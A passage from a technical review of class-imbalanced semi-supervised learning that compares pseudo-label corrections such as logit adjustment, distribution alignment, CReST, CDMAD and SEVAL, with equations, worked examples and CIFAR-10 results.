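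$$\tilde z=z-\lambda\log\hat p,\qquad \hat p\leftarrow m\,\hat p+(1-m)\,\bar p_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $\bar p_{\text{batch}}$ is the average prediction in the current batch, and $m$ controls how slowly the running average changes. With $\lambda=1$, the correction is the same as distribution alignment with an equal target for every class. Wang and colleagues warn that the model struggles to fit the data if the correction is too strong, and that a very weak correction barely reduces the bias.

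A running correction has an advantage over a fixed one when training is repeated. Suppose the second model in the two-class example learns its prior only from the 3,251 labels that logit adjustment selected. Its prior ratio is then 7.6, but a fixed correction still subtracts log 9. The minority share of the selected labels rises from 11.7% to 14.1% and then to 17.8% in the third round, further from the true 10%. If the correction instead subtracts the log of the current model's prior ratio, the share stays at 11.7%.

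Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, add a penalty to the loss and leave the individual predictions alone. Their proportion loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prop}}=-\sum_{l} q_l\log \hat p_l$$

where $q_l$ is the share of class $l$ in the labelled data and $\hat p_l$ is its average predicted probability in a batch of unlabelled images. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 but the predictions average 0.97 and 0.03, the loss is 0.378. Its minimum, 0.325, occurs when the two match.

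A batch rarely has the same class proportions as the whole dataset. At an imbalance ratio of 100, a batch of 448 images contains on average about two from the smallest of ten classes, and about one batch in six contains none. Akiba and colleagues therefore draw a new target for every batch, with the random variation that such sampling would produce, so that the network does not fit a single, slightly wrong target.

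They tested the loss on CIFAR-10, keeping nine labelled images in the smallest class throughout:

| Imbalance ratio | FixMatch | With DARP | With CReST and distribution alignment | With proportion loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 74.5% | 74.3% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| 100 | 71.1% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

The improvements over FixMatch are consistent but small, between 1.1 and 2.2 points. The loss also added 1.6 to 2.6 points to ReMixMatch, which already uses distribution alignment, so the two corrections are not interchangeable. But Akiba and colleagues chose the weight of the loss and the best point in training using a balanced validation set of 5,000 labelled images. At a ratio of 10, the training set had only about 370 labels, so someone with so few labels could not tune the method this way.

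### Sampling rare classes at a higher rate

CReST, the method of Wei and colleagues, changes how many pseudo-labels each class contributes. It trains a complete semi-supervised model, adds some of the model's pseudo-labels to the labelled set and trains again. With the $L$ classes sorted from largest to smallest, it adds examples predicted as class $l$ at the rate

$$\mu_l=\left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

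where $N_l$ is the number of labelled examples in class $l$ and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the rule favours small classes. The rate for the largest class depends on the size of the smallest, and vice versa. With ten classes and an imbalance ratio of 100, CReST keeps every example predicted as the smallest class and a fraction $0.01^\alpha$ of those predicted as the largest. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, that fraction is 10%, and the rate for the fifth-largest class is 28%. Within each class, CReST takes the most confident predictions first.

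In the two-class example with $\alpha=0.5$, the rule would select a third of the 9,378 majority labels and all 622 minority labels. Minority labels would make up 16.6% of the selection, but 26% of those minority labels would be wrong. The rule relies on high precision for small classes, and balanced test data may overstate that precision.

CReST+ adds distribution alignment with an adjustable target. It raises each class share to a power $t$ and rescales, so shares of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25% at $t=0.5$. Wei and colleagues start at $t=1$ and lower it each round, because a balanced target in the early rounds would produce too many wrong minority labels.

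With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, CReST beat FixMatch by 4.4 points at imbalance ratios of both 50 and 200, and CReST+ beat it by 4.8 and 8.0 points respectively. On ImageNet127, average recall rose by 7.9 points. Both methods take a lot of compute, because CReST needed 15 full rounds of training and CReST+ needed 6.

### Balancing the classifier

Even perfect pseudo-labels would leave a classifier biased if the training data are imbalanced, so many methods also correct the final classifier. CoSSL, like ABC, adds a second, more balanced classifier that shares the network's features. The features still come from ordinary training, and Li and colleagues say this makes them more robust than features learned with a balanced loss. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2023) uses several classifiers, called experts, each modelling a different class distribution.

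A correction after training can raise accuracy more than one made during it. Cheng and colleagues report results for labelled data with an imbalance ratio of 100 and unlabelled data with a ratio of 50. Using DARP during training raised FixMatch's accuracy from 73.9% to 77.3%. Applying logit adjustment to the finished model raised it to 82.3%, and retraining the final layer raised it to 82.7%.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *CDMAD*, use a blank, single-colour image, whose scores reflect the learned prior, to correct all the others. They subtract its scores, $g(\mathcal I)$, from the scores for every other image:

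$$g^*(x)=g(x)-g(\mathcal I)$$

The result is logit adjustment with a measured prior in place of the class counts. Lee and Kim apply it to the pseudo-labels during training and to the test predictions. In the two-class example, the point $x=0$ corresponds to the blank image because it is equally likely under both classes. The model's log-odds there equal its learned prior, so the correction stays accurate as that prior changes. With real images, the correction is exact only if the blank image gives no evidence for any class.

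CDMAD drops FixMatch's threshold and hard labels and trains on soft labels for every unlabelled image. At an imbalance ratio of 100, Cheng and colleagues list accuracies of 83.6% for CDMAD, 81.1% for ABC, 80.6% for DebiasPL and 71.5% for FixMatch. CDMAD's benefit depends on the method it corrects. Adding it to FlexMatch raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 68.4%.

Tian and colleagues argue that correcting the scores does not repair features that the network has learned badly for small classes. Their method, SC-SSL, adds an "expansive" classifier that accepts more pseudo-labels for those classes, including uncertain ones. A separate balanced classifier makes the final predictions, so the extra labels improve the shared features without directly skewing the output. At test time, SC-SSL also uses the balanced classifier's bias terms to correct its scores. Balanced sampling should have removed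 the part of these terms that reflects class size, so Tian and colleagues attribute the rest to bias from the training process itself.

To justify training on uncertain labels, they cite an earlier theorem that bounds the error by

$$\frac{2c}{c-3}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the fraction of examples whose predicted label changes when the image is altered. $c$, which must exceed 3, measures how far a small set of examples from a class extends to neighbouring examples of the same class. With $\mu$ at 2%, the bound is 10% if $c$ is 5 and 28% if $c$ is 3.5. The argument therefore depends on classes forming well-connected clusters, which is hard to check for a rare class with only a few labels.

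### How these corrections act during training

Cheng and colleagues analyse how a single training step changes the network's prediction for a blank image. To a good approximation, one step on a training example $x$ with label $y$ changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal I)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal T(\mathcal I)\,\mathcal K(\mathcal I,x)\,\mathcal G(x,y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $\mathcal G$ is the gap between the prediction for $x$ and its label. $\mathcal K$ measures how strongly an update on $x$ affects the scores for the blank image, and $\mathcal T$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

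If a network gives every picture the same prediction, the pushes from the different classes balance when that prediction matches the class prior. With nine dogs and one wolf, this happens at a probability of 0.9 for "dog", where each dog pushes the prediction up by 0.1 and the wolf pushes it down by 0.9.

Either giving the wolf nine times the weight or showing it nine times as often moves this balance point to 0.5. Cheng and colleagues' reweighting formula multiplies both $\mathcal K$ and $\mathcal G$ by the weight. This counts the weight twice, since weighting a loss scales the step only once, but it does not change the direction of the effect.

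Correcting the scores changes the label the network learns from. If a picture contains no useful evidence but the network predicts "dog" at 0.9, a hard pseudo-label would push that prediction towards 1. After the prior has been subtracted, the soft label is 0.5 for each class, so training lowers the prediction instead. This reduces the bias stored in the network, whereas a correction made only at test time leaves the weights unchanged. In experiments, the blank-image prediction became more skewed under FixMatch and less skewed under CDMAD.

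Another of their experiments compared the effects of wrong labels and imbalanced data by training a network on handwritten digits and tracking its prediction for an image of a 4. With balanced data, correct pseudo-labels raised the probability of "4" and incorrect ones lowered it. With imbalanced data, the prediction drifted towards the majority digit, 0, whether the pseudo-labels were right or wrong.

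Their own method, DyTrim, uses the blank image to decide how many labelled examples to drop from each class. If the network gives the blank image 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf", DyTrim drops the easiest 90% of dogs and 10% of wolves. From 900 dogs and 100 wolves, this leaves 90 of each, though the match is exact only with two classes. DyTrim also drops some of the unlabelled images that the network has already learned well. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it reached 84.8%, 1.2 points above CDMAD.

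### When the unlabelled class shares are unknown

Most corrections depend on the proportion of each class in the unlabelled data, which is unknown. The proportions in the labelled data can be a poor estimate. For example, a hospital might label equal numbers of healthy and sick patients even though most of its records come from healthy ones.

According to Lee and Kim, CReST, ABC, CoSSL and ReMixMatch's distribution alignment assume that the labelled and unlabelled sets have the same class shares. The proportion loss does too. DARP does not need this assumption during the main training, but the logit adjustment that researchers often add afterwards uses the labelled set's shares.

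The reversed two-class example, in which the class that is rare in the labelled data dominates the pool, shows the danger:

| Correction, threshold 0.95 | Labels accepted | Share given to the class that is now common (true share 90%) | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,021 | 26% | 38% |
| Distribution alignment to the labelled shares | about 4,030 | 1% | 75% |
| Logit adjustment with the labelled shares | 3,251 | 88% | 2% |

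Distribution alignment makes the errors much worse because it forces the predictions towards the wrong proportions. Logit adjustment works at first because it removes exactly the prior that the classifier learned. But if the next model learns its prior from the selected labels, subtracting the old prior again gives the common label to all but about 5 of the roughly 8,900 selected points.

Li and colleagues tested similar mismatches on CIFAR-10, with an imbalance ratio of 100 in the labelled data:

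| Unlabelled data | FixMatch | CReST+ | DARP | SEVAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same imbalance | 67.8% | 76.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Balanced | 73.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| Reversed imbalance | 62.5% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 79.2% |

A wrong assumption is not always harmful. CReST+ improved on FixMatch by 8.5 and 9.2 points in the first two cases, but by only 0.4 in the third, where the imbalance is reversed.

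One remedy is to estimate the shares from the model's own predictions. Saerens and colleagues proposed averaging the predictions, using the average as a new prior, recalculating the predictions and repeating. In the reversed example, the estimate for the common class rises from 10% to 43%, 69% and 80%, and approaches the true 90%. The procedure works well here because the model uses the exact distribution of each class. If the model confuses two classes, the estimate will be wrong.

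ACR, a method from 2023, simplifies the problem by comparing its estimate of the unlabelled class distribution with three preset "anchor" distributions: the same imbalance as in the labelled data, equal classes and the reverse imbalance. According to *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, ACR sets the strength of its logit adjustment by measuring how far the labelled and unlabelled distributions differ.

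*SimPro* (2024) tested what happens when none of the anchors fits. Its own method estimates an arbitrary distribution:

| Shape of the unlabelled data, CIFAR-10 | ACR | SimPro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same imbalance as labelled data | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Balanced | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Reversed | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Middle classes largest | 73.6% | 84.8% |
| First and last classes largest | 79.8% | 83.0% |

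ACR was competitive with SimPro when an anchor distribution matched the data, but fell 11.2 points behind in the worst mismatch. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gaps were only 1.0 and 2.2 points. SimPro improved slightly when given the correct anchor, so knowing the true distribution still helps a method that can estimate it.

Other methods also work without anchors. *Flexible Distribution Alignment* (2023) updates its target from the unlabelled data throughout training. *Decouple then Converge* (2024) trains a standard and a balanced branch of the network and uses one to estimate the class shares for the other. It also gives doubtful pseudo-labels less weight, because logit adjustment can assign too many examples to rare classes. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) reports better accuracy than ACR even when ACR is given the correct anchor. All of these estimates still depend on the classifier. Tian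 and colleagues point out that the quality of pseudo-labels in ACR and SimPro is limited by the quality of those methods' estimates.

Unlabelled data may also contain classes that the labelled data lack. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, combined balanced labelled data with imbalanced unlabelled data and added images from unknown classes. On SVHN with ten labels per class, the results were:

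| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| FixMatch | 89.7% |
| SC-SSL | 89.1% |
| CDMAD | 81.4% |
| Meta-Expert | 79.0% |
| SimPro | 59.6% |
| The method of Yuan and colleagues | 90.4% |

All four methods designed for class imbalance (SC-SSL, CDMAD, Meta-Expert and SimPro) did worse than plain FixMatch, three of them by a wide margin. FixMatch was also the best of the existing methods on CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class. A likely reason is that a classifier must assign every unknown image to a known class, which distorts any estimate of the class shares. A confidence threshold, which CDMAD normally doesn't use, at least excludes the unknown images that the model classifies with low confidence.

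Yuan and colleagues' method spreads the known classes evenly around a central point in the network's features and moves the most uncertain tenth of each batch towards that point. Li and colleagues found that the DARP correction still improved FixMatch's accuracy by 2.1 points on the Semi-Aves bird photographs, even with 800 unknown species.

### The objection to alignment and fixed adjustment

Li and colleagues argue that distribution alignment and fixed logit adjustment both use the wrong correction. They start from the rule that Saerens and colleagues used to adapt a classifier to new class shares. This rule multiplies each class's probability by the class's test share divided by its training share, and does not use the class shares of the unlabelled pool. Distribution alignment matches the predictions to those shares, so it keeps favouring common classes even if the test data are balanced.

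Logit adjustment has the right form, but it assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the classifier in the two-class example doubled all its log-odds, they would be $4x+4.39$. Subtracting log 9 would then move the boundary from −1.10 to −0.55, only halfway to 0. A real network's confidence changes throughout training, so the correct amount to subtract changes too.

SEVAL learns the correction from held-out labelled data. It chooses the offsets for each class that minimise the cross-entropy loss averaged over classes, so a class with few examples counts as much as any other. For the doubled log-odds, it would find the correct offset of 4.39. Li and colleagues report that their offsets improved the pseudo-labels throughout training, while DARP and logit adjustment tended to make them less accurate later in training.

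The case against distribution alignment depends on what the pseudo-labels are for. The rule with equal test shares gives the best classifier for balanced test data, but a classifier that uses the pool's own class shares labels an imbalanced pool most accurately. We can train on those labels and correct the classifier afterwards. Distribution alignment towards the correct shares helps by keeping the model's prior from drifting.

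The simpler corrections recover much of the benefit. With 500 labelled images in the largest CIFAR-10 class, DARP improved on FixMatch by 6.7 points, and SEVAL's offsets alone improved on it by 8.9. SEVAL requires held-out labels, but it still raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2% when the smallest class had only two labelled images.

### Do pretrained models change the picture?

A pretrained model starts with features learned from a much larger dataset, which should help it tell rare classes apart. In the two-class example, this would be like moving the class means further apart, which greatly reduces the skew. But pretraining does not guarantee balanced pseudo-labels. CLIP's pseudo-labels for ImageNet are uneven even though the dataset is balanced. Corrections such as DebiasPL can therefore still help a pretrained model. Wang and colleagues report that it improved on the best earlier results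 for classifying ImageNet without human labels by 9 points.

The Semi-Aves test used a network pretrained on ImageNet. The corrected methods all scored within a point of FixMatch when all the unlabelled birds belonged to known species. Pretraining may have left little to correct, but the dataset's mild imbalance could also explain the small differences. A direct test would compare pretrained and untrained networks at the same high imbalance ratio. Li and colleagues list pretrained models as a subject for future work.

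### A comparison on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues compared many of these methods at an imbalance ratio of 100, with 500 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images in the largest class:

| Method | What it corrects | Accuracy on balanced test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FixMatch | Nothing | 67.8% |
| FlexMatch | Thresholds | 74.0% |
| DARP | Predictions | 74.5% |
| SEVAL without its test-time correction | Predictions and thresholds | 77.7% |
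| ABC | Classifier | 78.9% |
| ACR | Predictions, thresholds and classifier | 80.2% |
| SEVAL | Predictions, thresholds and test scores | 82.8% |

SEVAL leads FlexMatch and DARP partly because it corrects its scores at test time, which they do not do in this comparison. This correction adds 5.1 points. SEVAL's lead over ACR varies, and on CIFAR-100 with 150 labelled images in the largest class it was 0.1 points (60.8% against 60.7%).

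The researchers who ran the comparison also designed the winning method. They took some of the other results, including those for DARP and ABC, from an earlier paper that used the same code. Results for the same method can differ considerably between research groups. These researchers obtained 68.4% for SimPro, while *SimPro* reports 80.7% at the same imbalance ratio and with the same numbers of images. They had changed SimPro to use hard pseudo-labels because its training sometimes failed. The ranking of simpler methods also differs between groups. With 1,500 labelled images in the largest class, they found FlexMatch slightly better than FixMatch, but Cheng and colleagues list FlexMatch as 3.8 points worse at the same imbalance ratio.

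A balanced test set also hides what the common classes lose. Li and colleagues give the accuracy for each class in the 500-label setting and an average weighted by how common each class is in the training data:

| Method | Largest class | Smallest class | Equal weight per class | Weighted by class size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FixMatch | 98.8% | 28.4% | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| DARP | 97.6% | 42.1% | 74.7% | 92.3% |
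| SEVAL | 89.3% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| SEVAL, adjusted for imbalanced test data | 98.0% | 59.5% | 78.0% | 92.5% |

On data as imbalanced as the training set, standard SEVAL makes more mistakes overall than FixMatch. The version in the last row, which learns its offsets for such data, matches FixMatch's overall accuracy and recognises twice as many images from the smallest class.
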